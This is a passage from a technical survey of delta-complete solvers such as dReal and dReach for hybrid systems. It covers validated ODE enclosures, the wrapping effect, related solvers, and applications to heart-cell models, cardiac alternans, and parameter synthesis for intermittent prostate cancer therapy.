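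Gao and colleagues also show that the solver can fail if any one condition is missing. An operator that always returned the initial box would break the first condition, and the search would never end. For the second, they take x² + 1 = 0 with x in [−1, 1] and an operator that prunes this interval to the single point 1. The solver would then return delta-sat, which is wrong for any δ below 2 because x² + 1 equals 2 at that point. An operator that always returned the empty set would break the third condition, and the solver would return unsat for every problem.

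The 2012 theorem states that the conditions are both necessary and sufficient, but it does not account for how accurate the computed ranges are. Suppose a solver computed the range of x² + 1 as [−10, 10] for every box. This range contains the true values, and an operator that never removed anything would meet all three conditions. The 2012 version of the algorithm stops when the box itself is small, so the solver would then return delta-sat for x² + 1 = 0 at any δ.

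The 2013 paper closes the gap by requiring that the computed range be no wider than the larger of δ and a fixed multiple of the box's width. Gao and colleagues say they added this requirement to avoid technical difficulties pointed out by Andreas Eggers and Martin Fränzle, who had worked on an earlier solver. For a differential equation, the requirement means the enclosure must narrow as the start box and the duration interval shrink.

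Forward pruning meets the three conditions almost by construction. It returns part of the original end box. If that part is not empty, it overlaps the enclosure, so the computed difference between the two contains zero. Pruning loses no true solutions because the enclosure contains them all. The same argument applies to the other two operators.

### Using invariants and bounds on the rates

Invariants make the problem harder in theory, but they also help the solver prune, because each of the three operators can keep only states that satisfy the invariant. For a simple range such as x ≥ 0.6, the operator only has to intersect intervals. For more complicated invariants, Gao and colleagues propose calling the solver recursively.

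Suppose x follows dx/dt = −x from an initial value in [1, 1.2], with the invariant x ≥ 0.6. The highest trajectory, which starts at 1.2, falls to 0.6 after 0.693 time units, so no flow can last longer. The solver can cut the duration from [0, 1] to [0, 0.693] without any information about the end state.

The printed definition of these stronger operators tests the invariant only at the possible end times, so it would not reject the ball that rises through its ceiling and lands again. The paper's text describes the intended method, which is to follow the trajectory and prune violations along the way. Using the definition alone would lead to false alarms, but it would not cause an unsafe system to be reported as safe.

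Bounds on the rates of change let the solver narrow the end box with little computation before it integrates the equation. If the rates stay between l and u throughout a flow of at most T time units, the end state lies in the start box plus [0, T]·[l, u]. In the example with a start in [1, 2], an invariant that keeps x between 0 and 2 limits the rate −x to [−2, 0]. A flow of at most 0.2 time units must then end in [0.6, 2], so it cannot end in [0.2, 0.5]. For T = 1, the same estimate gives [−1, 2], which excludes nothing. The method is most useful for short flows and tight invariants.

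### How a library computes an enclosure

The other cuts need a proper enclosure, which CAPD computes in small time steps. Taylor's theorem expresses the state after a step as a polynomial in the step length h plus a remainder. An ordinary numerical method drops the remainder, while a validated method bounds it. The remainder is hard to bound because it depends on the state at some unknown moment during the step.

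Most validated solvers handle this in two stages, as Zhang and Yap (2026) explain in *Covers for Initial Value Problem*. They first find a rough box F that contains the whole trajectory during the step. They then use F to bound the remainder, which gives a much tighter box for the end of the step:

x(h) ∈ x₀ + h·f₁(x₀) + … + hᵏ⁻¹·fₖ₋₁(x₀) + hᵏ·fₖ(F)

Here fᵢ(x) is the i-th Taylor coefficient of the solution that passes through x, and k is the order of the method.

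For the earlier equation dx/dt = −x, with x₀ = 1, h = 0.1 and k = 3, one candidate for F is [0.9, 1]. While x is in F, its rate of change is between −1 and −0.9, so during the step x stays within 1 + [0, 0.1]·[−1, −0.9] = [0.9, 1]. This interval lies inside F, so the trajectory cannot leave F during the step. According to *Monitoring Temporal Properties using Interval Analysis* (2016), a test of this kind also proves that a unique solution exists.

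The polynomial part is 1 − 0.1 + 0.005 = 0.905. The third coefficient is −x/6, so the remainder lies in −0.001·[0.9, 1]/6, which is about −0.000167 to −0.00015. The state after the step is therefore between 0.904833 and 0.904850. The true value, e^(−0.1), is about 0.904837. Even at this low order, the enclosure is less than 0.00002 wide. VNODE-LP, another validated solver, uses order 20 by default. These solvers also round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that rounding errors cannot exclude a true solution.

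The test for F can fail even at the smallest step the program allows, in which case the program produces no enclosure. Zhang and Yap call existing validated solvers "partially correct" because their results are right if they finish, but there is usually no proof that they finish. The delta-completeness theorem assumes that enclosures always exist and become as narrow as needed. An unsat answer from dReal is still safe, since it needs only enclosures that contain all solutions. But a library such as CAPD has not been proved to support the guarantee that dReal will always reach an answer.

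Zhang and Yap present an algorithm that always finishes if every starting point in the box has a solution for the whole duration. It divides the start box into pieces and covers the set of end states with many small boxes that extend no more than a chosen distance beyond that set.

### Why boxes grow when the system turns

Starting from a box instead of a single point leads to overestimates, even for simple equations. One cause is that interval arithmetic treats repeated uses of a variable as unrelated. For dx/dt = −x with x₀ in [1, 2] and a step of 0.1, the first two terms of the Taylor formula are x₀ − 0.1x₀, which equals 0.9x₀ and so lies in [0.9, 1.8]. If the program evaluates the two terms separately, it gets [1, 2] − [0.1, 0.2] = [0.8, 1.9], which is wider than the starting interval even though the true set has shrunk.

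The other cause is the wrapping effect. *Algorithm for rigorous integration of Delay Differential Equations* (2016) illustrates it with an idealised pendulum, x″ = −x, whose position and velocity move in a circle. A square of starting states turns without changing size or shape. But a box has sides parallel to the axes, so the smallest box around a square turned by 45 degrees is √2 times as wide as the square. If the program starts the next 45-degree turn from this box, the new box is wider by another factor of √2. After eight such turns, the square is back where it started, but the box is 16 times as wide as the square.

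Shorter steps make the problem worse. A step that turns the square by an angle θ of up to 90 degrees widens the box by a factor of cos θ + sin θ. A full turn in 360 one-degree steps widens it by a factor of about 480.

The usual remedy is to let the coordinate axes move with the set. *CAPD::DynSys* (Kapela, Mrozek and colleagues, 2020) describes the shapes that CAPD uses for this, and one of the most efficient is the doubleton, x + C·r₀ + Q·q. Here x is a central point, r₀ and q are boxes centred near zero, and C and Q are matrices. The term C·r₀ tracks how the flow turns and stretches the original box, while Q·q collects the errors added along the way in a box with its own tilted axes. For the pendulum, C turns with the square, so the repeated factors of √2 disappear.

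Taylor models describe the set with polynomials in the starting values. *Rigorous lower bounds for the domains of definition of extended generating functions* (2025) states that they avoid the wrapping effect "to very high order" and can carry large starting regions over long times. Kapela and colleagues agree that Taylor models are more accurate, but note that the computation they require grows quickly with the number of variables and the degree of the polynomials.

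Marian Mrozek started CAPD in the early 1990s for a computer-assisted proof of chaos in the Lorenz system, three equations derived from a model of convection. Kapela and colleagues say that it works well if the start set is not too big, the time is not very long and there are not too many variables. They consider 80 variables many. In one test on the Lorenz system, CAPD's enclosure became too wide to be useful after 25 time units.

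dReal cannot keep all the benefit of the tilted shapes, because it stores the end of each flow as an ordinary box and starts the next flow from there. Some wrapping therefore returns with every jump, and again whenever the solver restarts an integration from a pruned box. Splitting helps because smaller start boxes have smaller enclosures, but the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of variables that need splitting.

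### Earlier solvers that combined logic and differential equations

dReal was not the first solver of this kind. A group around Eggers and Fränzle had added differential equations to their solver iSAT in 2008, using a simple Taylor integrator of their own. *Improving SAT Modulo ODE for Hybrid Systems Analysis* (2011) replaced it with VNODE-LP. Eggers, Ramdani and colleagues (2012), in *Improving the SAT modulo ODE approach to hybrid systems analysis*, then extended the resulting solver, iSAT-ODE. It already pruned the start, end and duration of a flow in much the same way as dReal. Gao and colleagues say that they strengthened and formalised such earlier operators so that they could prove delta-completeness.

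iSAT-ODE does not have a separate SAT solver that picks a combination of constraints. It splits the intervals directly and works out which constraints must then hold. It also stores each result about a differential equation as a new logical condition and copies it to the other steps of the unrolled formula, so that it does not have to repeat the integration. In 2012 Eggers and colleagues began to store the Taylor coefficients as well, which let them tighten an enclosure for any part of a time step without integrating again. On a model with two water tanks, this made some runs more than ten times faster and a few slightly slower.

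iSAT-ODE can also compute enclosures by bracketing, which replaces a box of starting points with a lower and an upper trajectory that bound all the others. For dx/dt = −x with x starting in [1, 2], the trajectories from 1 and 2 are enough. Bracketing works well when the signs of certain derivatives stay constant and the system settles down, but it does badly on oscillations. For a pendulum-like system with both variables starting in [1, 2], the bounds exceeded the plotted range after three integration steps, while VNODE-LP's direct enclosure remained usable. iSAT-ODE therefore computes both enclosures and keeps their overlap.

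The solvers differ most in what they report when they cannot rule out a tiny box. iSAT-ODE returns "unknown" and offers the box as a candidate solution, with no guarantee that the box contains a solution or is even close to one. dReal returns "delta-sat", which guarantees that the weakened formula has a solution. hydlogic, presented in *An Interval-based SAT Modulo ODE Solver for Model Checking Nonlinear Hybrid Systems* (Ishii, Ueda and Hosobe, 2011), can prove that the exact model reaches the unsafe state. It applies the interval Newton method, which can show that a box contains exactly one solution of an equation, to the moment when a trajectory meets the guard of a jump. If this proof succeeds for every jump on the way to the unsafe state, the counterexample is real.

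This stronger answer is not always available, because hydlogic requires each guard to be an equation with a differentiable function and returns "unknown" if it can neither confirm nor rule out a jump. The interval Newton method typically fails when a trajectory touches a guard without crossing it. An exact solution exists in that case, so a delta-complete solver must return delta-sat.

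## Heart cells: ruling out a model and finding values that block a beat

Models of heart cells were an early test of whether dReal and dReach could handle realistic equations. A heart muscle cell contracts when it produces an electrical pulse called an action potential. A stimulus from neighbouring cells raises the voltage across the cell's membrane. If the voltage rises far enough, channels in the membrane open and ions rush in, so the voltage rises sharply before slowly returning to rest. A cell that no longer responds this way has lost excitability, which can disrupt the wave of contraction and lead to tachycardia (a dangerously fast heartbeat) or fibrillation (a chaotic one).

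In *Parameter Synthesis for Cardiac Cell Hybrid Models Using δ-Decisions*, Liu, Kong and colleagues (2014) applied dReach to two models of this pulse. They asked whether each could reproduce the pulse of one particular cell type, and which parameter values stop a cell from firing.

### Four modes and a sigmoid

The models carry their developers' names: Bueno-Cherry-Fenton (BCF) and Fenton-Karma (FK). In both, u is the voltage, scaled so that a resting cell has u = 0. The BCF model also has three gates, v, w and s, which describe how far different groups of ion channels are open. A stimulus of strength ε, normally 1, lasts for one millisecond. As u rises, the cell passes through four modes:

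| Mode | Starts when | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | at rest | The cell waits for a stimulus |
| 2 | u ≥ 0.006 | Gate v starts to close, and u decays at a different rate |
| 3 | u ≥ 0.13 | Gate w also closes, and potassium and calcium currents drive u |
| 4 | u ≥ 0.3 | Sodium channels open fast and u shoots up to its peak |

The numbers are the standard thresholds of the BCF model. Reaching mode 4 means the cell fires, so whether the cell can fire is a bounded reachability question with mode 4 as the goal.

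Gao and colleagues had already used equations of this type as a benchmark in 2013. With simplified names for the constants, the voltage and the gate s in mode 4 follow

du/dt = ε + g₁v(u − θ)(U − u) + g₂ws − g₃(u)

ds/dt = g₄(σ(2k(u − c)) − s)

where σ is the sigmoid, θ is the threshold of mode 4, and U, k, c, g₁, g₂ and g₄ are constants. The term with g₁ is the fast inward current, the term with g₂ is the slow inward current, and g₃(u) is the outward current. The gate s moves towards a sigmoid of the voltage, which is close to 0 at low voltage and close to 1 at high voltage. Biologists often use sigmoids for such switches, and the function is the same as the activation in a sigmoid network.

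The FK model has no gate s. Its slow current contains the sigmoid directly, as if s reached its steady-state value instantly. This difference affects the shape of the pulse.

### Normal and weak stimuli

Liu and colleagues set δ to 0.0001 and obtained these answers:

| Question | BCF | FK |
|---|---|---|
| Can the cell fire with ε from 0.9 to 1.1? | delta-sat, 303 s | delta-sat, 216 s |
| Can it fire with ε from 0 to 0.25? | unsat, 2.09 s | unsat, 0.78 s |
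| Can it produce a spike-and-dome pulse? | delta-sat, 7,904 s | unsat, 0.06 s |

The first row checks that the models can fire, since a model that never fires would be useless. The second row tests whether they ignore weak stimuli such as noise, as a healthy cell should. The unsat answers prove that neither model fires for any ε in the range. In the BCF model, this is because a stimulus of 0.25 lasting one millisecond raises u by at most about 0.25, less than the 0.3 needed to reach mode 4.

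These proofs hold only for the starting state and the jumps in the formula. Liu and colleagues do not give the maximum number of jumps, but their formulas for the first two rows have 53 variables, the same number that Gao and colleagues list for the three-jump formulas in the 2014 dReach paper. Three jumps would cover a direct climb from mode 1 to mode 4, but not a cell that drops back to a lower mode and then climbs again. That seems unlikely after a single short stimulus.

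### Ruling out the Fenton-Karma model

Epicardial cells, which are in the outer layer of the heart wall, have a characteristic voltage pulse that spikes, dips, and then rises again to a broad dome. Cells in the inner layer do not show this dip. A model of epicardial cells should produce the spike and dome for at least some parameter values.

Liu and colleagues described the shape with three extra modes:

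- Mode 5 can start after 1 millisecond and switches the stimulus off.
- Mode 6 can start after 10 milliseconds and has the invariant 1.0 ≤ u ≤ 1.15, for the dip.
- Mode 7 can start after 30 milliseconds and has the invariant 1.18 ≤ u ≤ 2.0, for the dome.

A model passes the test if it can reach mode 7. For the FK model, Liu and colleagues let ε vary from 0.9 to 1.1 and two parameters of the slow current, τsi and us, vary over [1, 2] and [0.5, 2]. dReach returned unsat. They concluded that the FK model cannot produce the shape with reasonable parameter values and is unsuitable for epicardial cells. Strictly, unsat rules the model out only for this box, with all other parameters fixed. (The text gives the same free parameters for the BCF run, but the table of results lists them only for FK. This makes no difference to the BCF result, which needs only one suitable trajectory.)

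The test as printed has a problem. At the jump from mode 6 to mode 7, the voltage u must be at most 1.15 to satisfy one invariant and at least 1.18 to satisfy the other, and the paper does not mention a jump that resets it. Under this description no model could reach mode 7, so we would learn nothing specific to FK from the unsat answer. This would also explain why the answer took only 0.06 seconds.

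dReach nevertheless returned delta-sat for the BCF model, and a δ of 0.0001 is far too small to account for a gap of 0.03. So either the file that Liu and colleagues ran differs from their description, or dReach did not fully enforce the invariants at the jump. Anyone who wants to rely on the FK result should check the model file first.

The conclusion is probably right, because a short argument reaches it without a solver. After the stimulus ends, the FK model's gates v and w only close during a pulse. While u is between θ and U, the inward currents at any given voltage therefore weaken over time, whereas the outward current depends only on the voltage. If u falls through some level, the net current at that level must already be outward, and it becomes more outward later. The voltage can't rise through that level again, so a dip followed by a dome is impossible. In the BCF model, s can keep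 opening after the spike and strengthen the slow inward current, so the voltage can rise again.

### Parameter values that stop the cell from firing

Liu and colleagues then looked for parameter values that keep the BCF cell from reaching mode 4. Grosu and others had earlier approximated the BCF model with simpler, piecewise-multiaffine equations that have different parameters, but dReach could work with the original equations and parameters.

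The parameter τo1 controls how fast the voltage decays in mode 1. Liu and colleagues searched between 0 and 0.01 for the threshold below which the cell stays in mode 1. They repeatedly tested the midpoint of the remaining range with dReach, continuing in the lower half if it returned delta-sat and in the upper half if it returned unsat, until the range was narrower than δ. This gave a threshold of 0.006. The same method gave a threshold of 0.13 for τo2, the corresponding parameter in mode 2, below which the cell never reaches mode 3.

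A search of this kind assumes that a single threshold separates the values that block firing from those that allow it. Liu and colleagues did not need this assumption for values below the threshold, because they also ran dReach on the whole intervals (0, 0.006) and (0, 0.13). Both runs returned unsat in under a second, which proves that every value in these intervals blocks firing, within the bounds of the formula and with the other parameters fixed. They did not prove that every value above the thresholds lets the cell fire.

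Both thresholds agree with the equations. In mode 1, the voltage u follows du/dt = ε − u/τo1, so it levels off at ε·τo1. With ε = 1, it can reach the next mode at u = 0.006 only if τo1 is larger than 0.006. In mode 2 it levels off at ε·τo2, which has to exceed 0.13. The thresholds depend on the stimulus ε, so with ε = 0.9 the τo1 threshold would be about 0.0067. Both are far below healthy values, which are about 400 for τo1 and 6 for τo2 in the standard epicardial model.

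The interval for τo1 also shows that a solver can return a more informative answer than its guarantee requires. The weakened model needs u to reach only 0.0059, so values of τo1 just below 0.006 would satisfy it. Delta-sat would therefore also have been a correct answer, but dReach returned unsat.

The third result is much weaker. Whether the cell gets from mode 3 to mode 4 depends on two parameters of the outward current, τso1 and τso2. Liu and colleagues sampled values of τso2 between 0 and 100, searched for the threshold of τso1 at each one, and fitted a straight line through the results. They report that the cell cannot fire if

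6.2·τso1 + τso2 ≥ 9.9.

The line is fitted, not proved, so points near it may lie on the wrong side. The inequality also appears to point the wrong way. Small values of these parameters mean a strong outward current, which holds the voltage down, and the search was for blocked cells with τso1 below a threshold. The paper's example of a blocked cell has τso1 = 1.2 and τso2 = 1.0, for which the left side is only 8.44. With the standard values, about 30 and 1, the left side is roughly 187 and the cell fires normally.

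Reversing the sign does not resolve the problem. To confirm the condition, Liu and colleagues report an unsat run over a box with ranges [10, 40] and [0.5, 2], but the paper labels both ranges τso1. Whichever range belongs to which parameter, the whole box lies on the "≥ 9.9" side. If τso1 has the range [10, 40], the box also contains the standard values. These inconsistencies make the third condition unreliable, but the two intervals for τo1 and τo2 still hold.

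### Longer trajectories

Gao and colleagues used a similar cell model to test how dReal copes with many jumps. They call it the atrial fibrillation model, although it describes a single cell and fibrillation is a disorder of the tissue. The longest formula in the 2013 paper has 55 jumps, 280 differential equations and 616 variables. Gao and colleagues ran it with δ = 0.001, and dReal needed 19,990 seconds, or about five and a half hours, to return delta-sat. The 2014 paper reports much shorter times for the cases it repeats:

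| Jumps | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 43 s | 0.03 to 8.9 s |
| 7 | 699 s | 10.5 s |
| 23 | 4,528 s | 135 s |
| 55 | 19,990 s | – |

The machines were of the same type, but the formulas differed, so the speed-up can't be credited to the solver alone. For 23 jumps, for example, the earlier formula has 246 variables and the later one has 293.

In the 2013 results, the time per jump rises from about 100 seconds at 7 jumps to about 360 at 55, far more slowly than the exponential growth possible in the theoretical worst case. However, every formula with more than three jumps was delta-sat, so the solver only had to find one suitable trajectory, not exclude them all. All the unsat answers for this model come from the three-jump cases in the 2014 paper, where Gao and colleagues report times between 0.03 and 8.9 seconds. The long runs therefore do not show how long it would take to prove a cell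 safe over dozens of jumps.

### A cell under regular pacing

A heart cell stimulated at a constant rate normally responds with pulses of equal length, but in some conditions long and short pulses alternate. Cardiologists call this alternans and treat it as a warning sign of life-threatening fibrillation. In *Bifurcation Analysis of Cardiac Alternans Using δ-Decidability*, Islam, Byrne and colleagues (2016) used dReach to find where alternans begins.

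They chose the Mitchell-Schaeffer model, which has only a voltage u and one gate h:

du/dt = hu²(1 − u)/τin − u/τout + stimulus

The gate opens at the rate (1 − h)/τopen while u is below 0.1, and otherwise closes at the rate h/τclose. The stimulus has a strength of 0.2 and lasts one millisecond. The pacing interval is the time from the start of one stimulus to the start of the next.

The length of a pulse is the time that u stays at or above 0.2. Islam and colleagues say that a cell shows alternans if the ratio of two successive lengths differs from 1 by more than a chosen tolerance. To express this as a reachability question, they combined the cell model with an observer, an extra automaton that measures the pulses. It skips the first two beats so that the cell can settle, times the next two, and enters a trap mode if those two do not meet the condition for alternans. The combined automaton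 has 11 modes. A second version tests for the opposite condition.

dReach checks whether any value in a given parameter range produces alternans, and whether any value produces a regular beat. If one check returns unsat, every value in the range produces the other behaviour. If both return delta-sat, the algorithm splits the range in half and repeats the checks on each half, until only a narrow interval remains undecided. Unlike the search by Liu and colleagues, this method does not assume a single threshold, because each classified range has its own unsat result.

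With a tolerance of 1%, the results were:

| Parameter | Alternans | Regular beat | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacing interval (ms) | 300 to 332.4714 | from 332.4716 | 81,162 s |
| τin | 0.3 to 0.3729 | 0.3730 to 0.4 | 176,010 s |
| τout | 4.9995 to 6 | 3 to 4.9990 | 66,000 s |
| τclose | 131.8586 to 150 | 130 to 131.8584 | 84,938 s |
| τopen | 7.5 to 20 | none found | 110,231 s |

Each analysis took between 18 and 49 hours for a model with just two physical variables. (The paper gives the range of pacing intervals as 300 to 330 milliseconds, but two of its results extend to 350, and the boundary in the table lies above 330.)

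The boundary for the pacing interval has an uncertainty of only 0.0002 milliseconds. Changing the tolerance from 1% to 10% has a much larger effect, moving the boundary from about 332.5 to 311.9 milliseconds. Some of the model's approximations are also cruder than the solver's. For example, the observer ignores the part of a pulse that falls within the one-millisecond stimulus. Islam and colleagues also removed several jumps from the automaton, reasoning that a normally firing cell never takes them, so the proofs assume that the cell fires on every beat. The proofs cover four beats from a single starting state and do not show that the alternation continues.

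Repeated splitting becomes slow when several parameters vary together, because the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of parameters. *Probabilistic reachability for multi-parameter bifurcation analysis of cardiac alternans* (Islam, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2019) reduced the automaton to five modes and varied two or three parameters at a time. It used SReach, which runs dReach on randomly sampled parameter values and estimates probabilities from the answers. This method can label a region as very likely to produce alternans, but it no longer proves that every value in the region does so. Alternans was more likely with short pacing intervals, low values of τin, and high values of τout and τclose, which agrees with the single-parameter results.

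### Pacemakers and defibrillators

The stimulus in these studies follows a fixed schedule, whereas a pacemaker senses the heart's own beats and delivers a stimulus when one is missing, so it forms a closed loop with the heart. The main studies of such loops used tools other than dReach.

One reason is that much of a pacemaker's logic concerns the time between beats. A timed automaton, whose only variables are clocks, can describe this, and its reachability is decidable without any tolerance. Uppaal is a model checker for these automata. *Show, Don't Tell* (2024), a paper on learning pacemaker behaviour from demonstrations, describes a hand-built Uppaal model from 2012 that its developers used to verify complex features such as the response to tachycardia caused by the pacemaker itself. Alur, Giacobbe and colleagues analysed a two-lead pacemaker in Uppaal and in SpaceEx, a reachability tool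 for hybrid systems. In *Hybrid automata model of the heart for formal verification of pacemakers*, Andalam, Malik and colleagues used SpaceEx to compute the voltages that a single cell of their heart model can reach.

In *Invariant Verification of Nonlinear Hybrid Automata Networks of Cardiac Cells*, Huang, Fan and colleagues combined simulations of networks of nonlinear cells with bounds on how far nearby trajectories can drift apart. Like a validated enclosure, the resulting set contains all reachable states, but the method does not use delta-decisions.

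An implantable defibrillator delivers a strong shock when it detects a dangerous rhythm. Timing alone is not enough to tell dangerous rhythms from harmless ones, so the device also analyses the shape of the electrical signal. In *Model Checking Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillators*, Abbas, Jang and colleagues (2015) modelled the heart as a grid of cells, each a small hybrid automaton, and added models of the electrodes and the detection algorithm. They mention delta-reachability as one possible approach to similar systems but take a different one. They proved that a finite-state model can simulate the whole loop, because every flow and jump moves the state forward in a fixed direction and the state cannot return to the same region infinitely often. A model checker could in principle explore such a model completely, and they showed that reachable sets from SpaceEx are suitable for building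 the model. Their results are theoretical, and they left building a working checker to later research.

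## Prostate cancer therapy and other biological models: finding parameter values

For the heart cells, dReach proved that certain parameter values block a beat. It can also search for values that produce a desired outcome, for example to find a drug schedule that keeps a tumour small. The user leaves the unknown parameters free, states the desired outcome as the goal, and reads the values off the witness. Researchers call this parameter synthesis.

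### Reading values off a witness

Liu (2020), in *A Model Checking-based Analysis Framework for Systems Biology Models*, writes H(p) for a hybrid automaton with parameters p. The synthesis problem is to find values of p for which H(p) reaches a given set of states. The formula puts "there exist parameter values" in front of the bounded reachability formula, and the same values apply in every flow and jump. An unsat answer means that no values in the given ranges work. A delta-sat answer comes with a witness that includes a value for each parameter.

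Fitting a model to data has the same form. Given measurements a₁, …, aₖ at times t₁, …, tₖ, Gao and colleagues ask whether there are parameters p and a starting state x₀ such that

a₁ = y(p, t₁, x₀) ∧ … ∧ aₖ = y(p, tₖ, x₀)

where y is the solution of the differential equations. The delta-weakening lets each prediction miss its measurement by δ. Biological measurements are usually much noisier than that, so a modeller would replace each equation with a band around the measured value.

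In synthesis, delta-sat is the desired answer and unsat the undesired one, the reverse of a safety check. A spurious delta-sat is only a false alarm in a safety check, but in synthesis it could lead someone to recommend a treatment that fails in the exact model, so the witness needs to be checked.

One way to check a witness is to simulate the original equations with its parameter values. Gao and colleagues did something similar for an early prostate cancer benchmark, for which dReal had found witnesses in about six minutes, plotting the witness next to simulation data over 500 time units. Another way is to run a second query with the parameters fixed at the witness's values and the bad outcome as the goal. If this query returns unsat, the exact model cannot reach the bad outcome with those values, within the query's bounds.

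### A model of intermittent hormone therapy

Prostate cancer cells depend on androgens, hormones such as testosterone, so doctors treat advanced cases by suppressing these hormones. With continuous treatment, most patients relapse, after a median of 18 to 24 months, because some cancer cells can grow without much androgen. Intermittent treatment pauses when the blood level of a tumour marker, prostate-specific antigen (PSA), falls to a lower threshold r₀ and resumes when it rises to an upper threshold r₁. Clinical trials found that intermittent treatment improved quality of life and cost less, but whether it delays relapse depends on the patient and the schedule.

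In *Towards Personalized Prostate Cancer Therapy Using Delta-Reachability Analysis*, Liu, Kong and colleagues (2014) used dReach to look for suitable thresholds for individual patients. They needed concrete parameter values, and tools that compute a set containing all reachable states do not directly provide these.

Their automaton has two modes, on treatment and off treatment, and these variables:

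- x, the population of hormone-sensitive cancer cells
- y, the population of resistant cancer cells
- z, the androgen level
- v, the PSA level, a weighted sum of x and y
- w, the time spent in the current mode, which can also end a treatment period

On treatment, z falls towards a low basal level. Off treatment, the body restores it to its normal level z₀. The two cell populations follow

dx/dt = (αₓσ(k₂(z − k₁)) − βₓσ(k₄(k₃ − z)) − m₁(1 − z/z₀) − λₓ)x + μₓ

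dy/dt = m₁(1 − z/z₀)x + (α_y(1 − d·z/z₀) − β_y)y

where σ is the sigmoid. In the first equation, the sigmoid terms are growth, which needs androgen, and death, which speeds up without it. The term with m₁ describes sensitive cells that turn into resistant ones when androgen is low. The constants λₓ and μₓ are a basal loss and a basal production.

Earlier models by Ideta and others used a flatter curve than the sigmoid, so the first drop in androgen had little effect. Liu and colleagues chose sigmoids because PSA fell immediately in most patients, often halving within 60 days. They tested this choice by checking whether PSA can halve within 60 days for any x(0) between 20 and 30. dReach returned delta-sat for their model and unsat for Ideta's.

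That comparison is weaker than it looks because only x(0) could vary. The paper also lists the same parameter table for both runs. If Ideta's model ran with those values, the test was unfair, because Liu and colleagues had fitted them to the sigmoid version and they mean something different in Ideta's formula.

### Three hypotheses about resistant cells

No marker distinguishes the two cell types in a living patient, so researchers do not know how resistant cells respond to androgen. Different values of the constant d represent three hypotheses about this response. Liu and colleagues tested whether each hypothesis allows a year without relapse. They defined the absence of relapse by the invariants 0 ≤ v ≤ 30 and 0 ≤ y ≤ 1. They left r₀ free between 0 and 7.99 nanograms per millilitre and r₁ free between 8 and 15, and set δ to 0.001.

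| Hypothesis | Resistant cells at normal androgen | Answer | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| H₁: d = 0 | grow as fast as under treatment | unsat | 3.94 s |
| H₂: d = 1 − β_y/α_y | stay constant | unsat | 5.26 s |
| H₃: d = 1 | shrink | delta-sat | 472 s |

The growth rates make these answers plausible. For Patient 1, α_y is 0.0242 per day and β_y is 0.0168, so with almost no androgen the resistant cells grow by about 0.7% a day. Under H₁ they grow at this rate whatever the schedule, increasing about 15-fold in a year, so any starting value of y above roughly 0.07 would lead to a value above the limit of 1. Under H₃ they shrink by about 1.7% a day at normal androgen, so a schedule with about 30% of the time off treatment can prevent net growth.

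Liu and colleagues conclude that only H₃ agrees with Patient 1's record, which shows that suitable treatment can prevent a relapse for years. But the two unsat answers hold only when the other parameters are fixed at Patient 1's fitted values. For example, the resistant cells would not multiply on their own under H₁ if α_y were below β_y.

### Thresholds for four patients

The patient data came from a Canadian phase II trial of intermittent treatment in men whose cancer had returned after radiotherapy. Liu and colleagues fitted the model to each patient's PSA measurements with an evolutionary search, then asked dReach for thresholds that would prevent a relapse for the following year. They report these results:

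| Patient | Pause treatment at PSA (r₀) | Resume treatment at PSA (r₁) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2 | 10.8 |
| 11 | none found | none found |
| 15 | 1.9 | 8.0 |
| 26 | 4.6 | 10.7 |

The search took 526 seconds for Patient 1. Two other delta-sat runs took 28 and 203 seconds, and the unsat run took 0.3 seconds. The text lists the unsat run under Patient 15, but both the text and the table list Patient 11 as the one without a suitable schedule, so the run numbers are probably mixed up.

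Liu and colleagues suggest that Patient 11 may already have had many resistant cells late in the trial. If y was above 1 at the start, the patient had relapsed by definition and no schedule could satisfy the invariants. That would also explain the quick answer. For Patient 15, r₁ is at the edge of the search range, so thresholds below 8 might work too.

For one simulated patient in the same paper, intermittent treatment with r₀ = 4 and r₁ = 10 does not help, but raising r₁ to 10.6 avoids or delays the relapse. (The paper gives the death rate of this patient's resistant cells as 0.189 per day, probably a misprint for 0.0189, since at 0.189 they would die out on any schedule.) A single pair of thresholds from a witness is therefore a fragile recommendation for a doctor, because it does not show how far the thresholds can move before the treatment stops working.

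Liu and colleagues plotted simulated witness trajectories for H₃, but they did not report a second query that would prove the schedules safe in the exact model. Such a query would be particularly useful because relapse is defined entirely by invariants, and the spike-and-dome test left some doubt about how dReach enforces them at jumps. The unsat answers for H₁ and H₂ suggest that the invariants did have an effect in this model.

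They also compared the model's PSA and androgen curves with the four patients' records and found good agreement. They had fitted the parameters to the PSA data, so the agreement on PSA shows that the model can reproduce a patient's past, but not that it can predict the next year. No patient in the study was treated using the suggested thresholds. Liu and colleagues write that experimental validation might take years of clinical studies, and in 2020 Liu still called the work a proof of concept.

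### From one witness to a guaranteed set

A guaranteed set is a region of parameter values that all produce the desired behaviour. The alternans study found such ranges with a pair of opposite queries, splitting any range that neither query settled. Shmarov and Zuliani (2014), in *Probabilistic bounded reachability for hybrid systems with continuous nondeterministic and probabilistic parameters*, describe the same approach for boxes of parameter values. One query checks whether any value in the box can reach the goal, and unsat rules out the whole box. The other checks whether any value can fail to reach the goal, and unsat certifies the whole box. A large δ can leave more boxes undecided, but it can't make either unsat result wrong.

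Madsen, Shmarov and Zuliani (2015) presented BioPSy, a tool that finds guaranteed parameter sets for biological models. BioPSy calls dReal directly rather than through dReach, and handles only models without mode switches. The user supplies the differential equations, a time series of measurements, the noise to allow around each measurement, ranges for the unknown parameters, and a minimum box size.

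Madsen and colleagues give the example dx/dt = kt, with measurements x = 0, 1, 4 and 9 at t = 0, 1, 2 and 3 and an allowed error of 0.1. The solution is x = kt²/2, so k = 2 fits perfectly. BioPSy takes the measurements one at a time and carries the surviving boxes forward. At t = 3, the model predicts x = 4.5k, which must lie between 8.9 and 9.1. Three possible boxes show the different outcomes:

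| Box for k | Predicted x at t = 3 | Can a value fit? | Can a value fail? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1.5, 1.9] | 6.75 to 8.55 | unsat | not needed | no value fits |
| [1.99, 2.01] | 8.955 to 9.045 | delta-sat | unsat | every value fits |
| [2, 2.05] | 9 to 9.225 | delta-sat | delta-sat | split |

The exact answer is the interval from about 1.978 to 2.022. BioPSy can never decide a box that contains one of these endpoints, so it splits such boxes down to the minimum size and then reports them as undecided.

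### BioPSy on the prostate data

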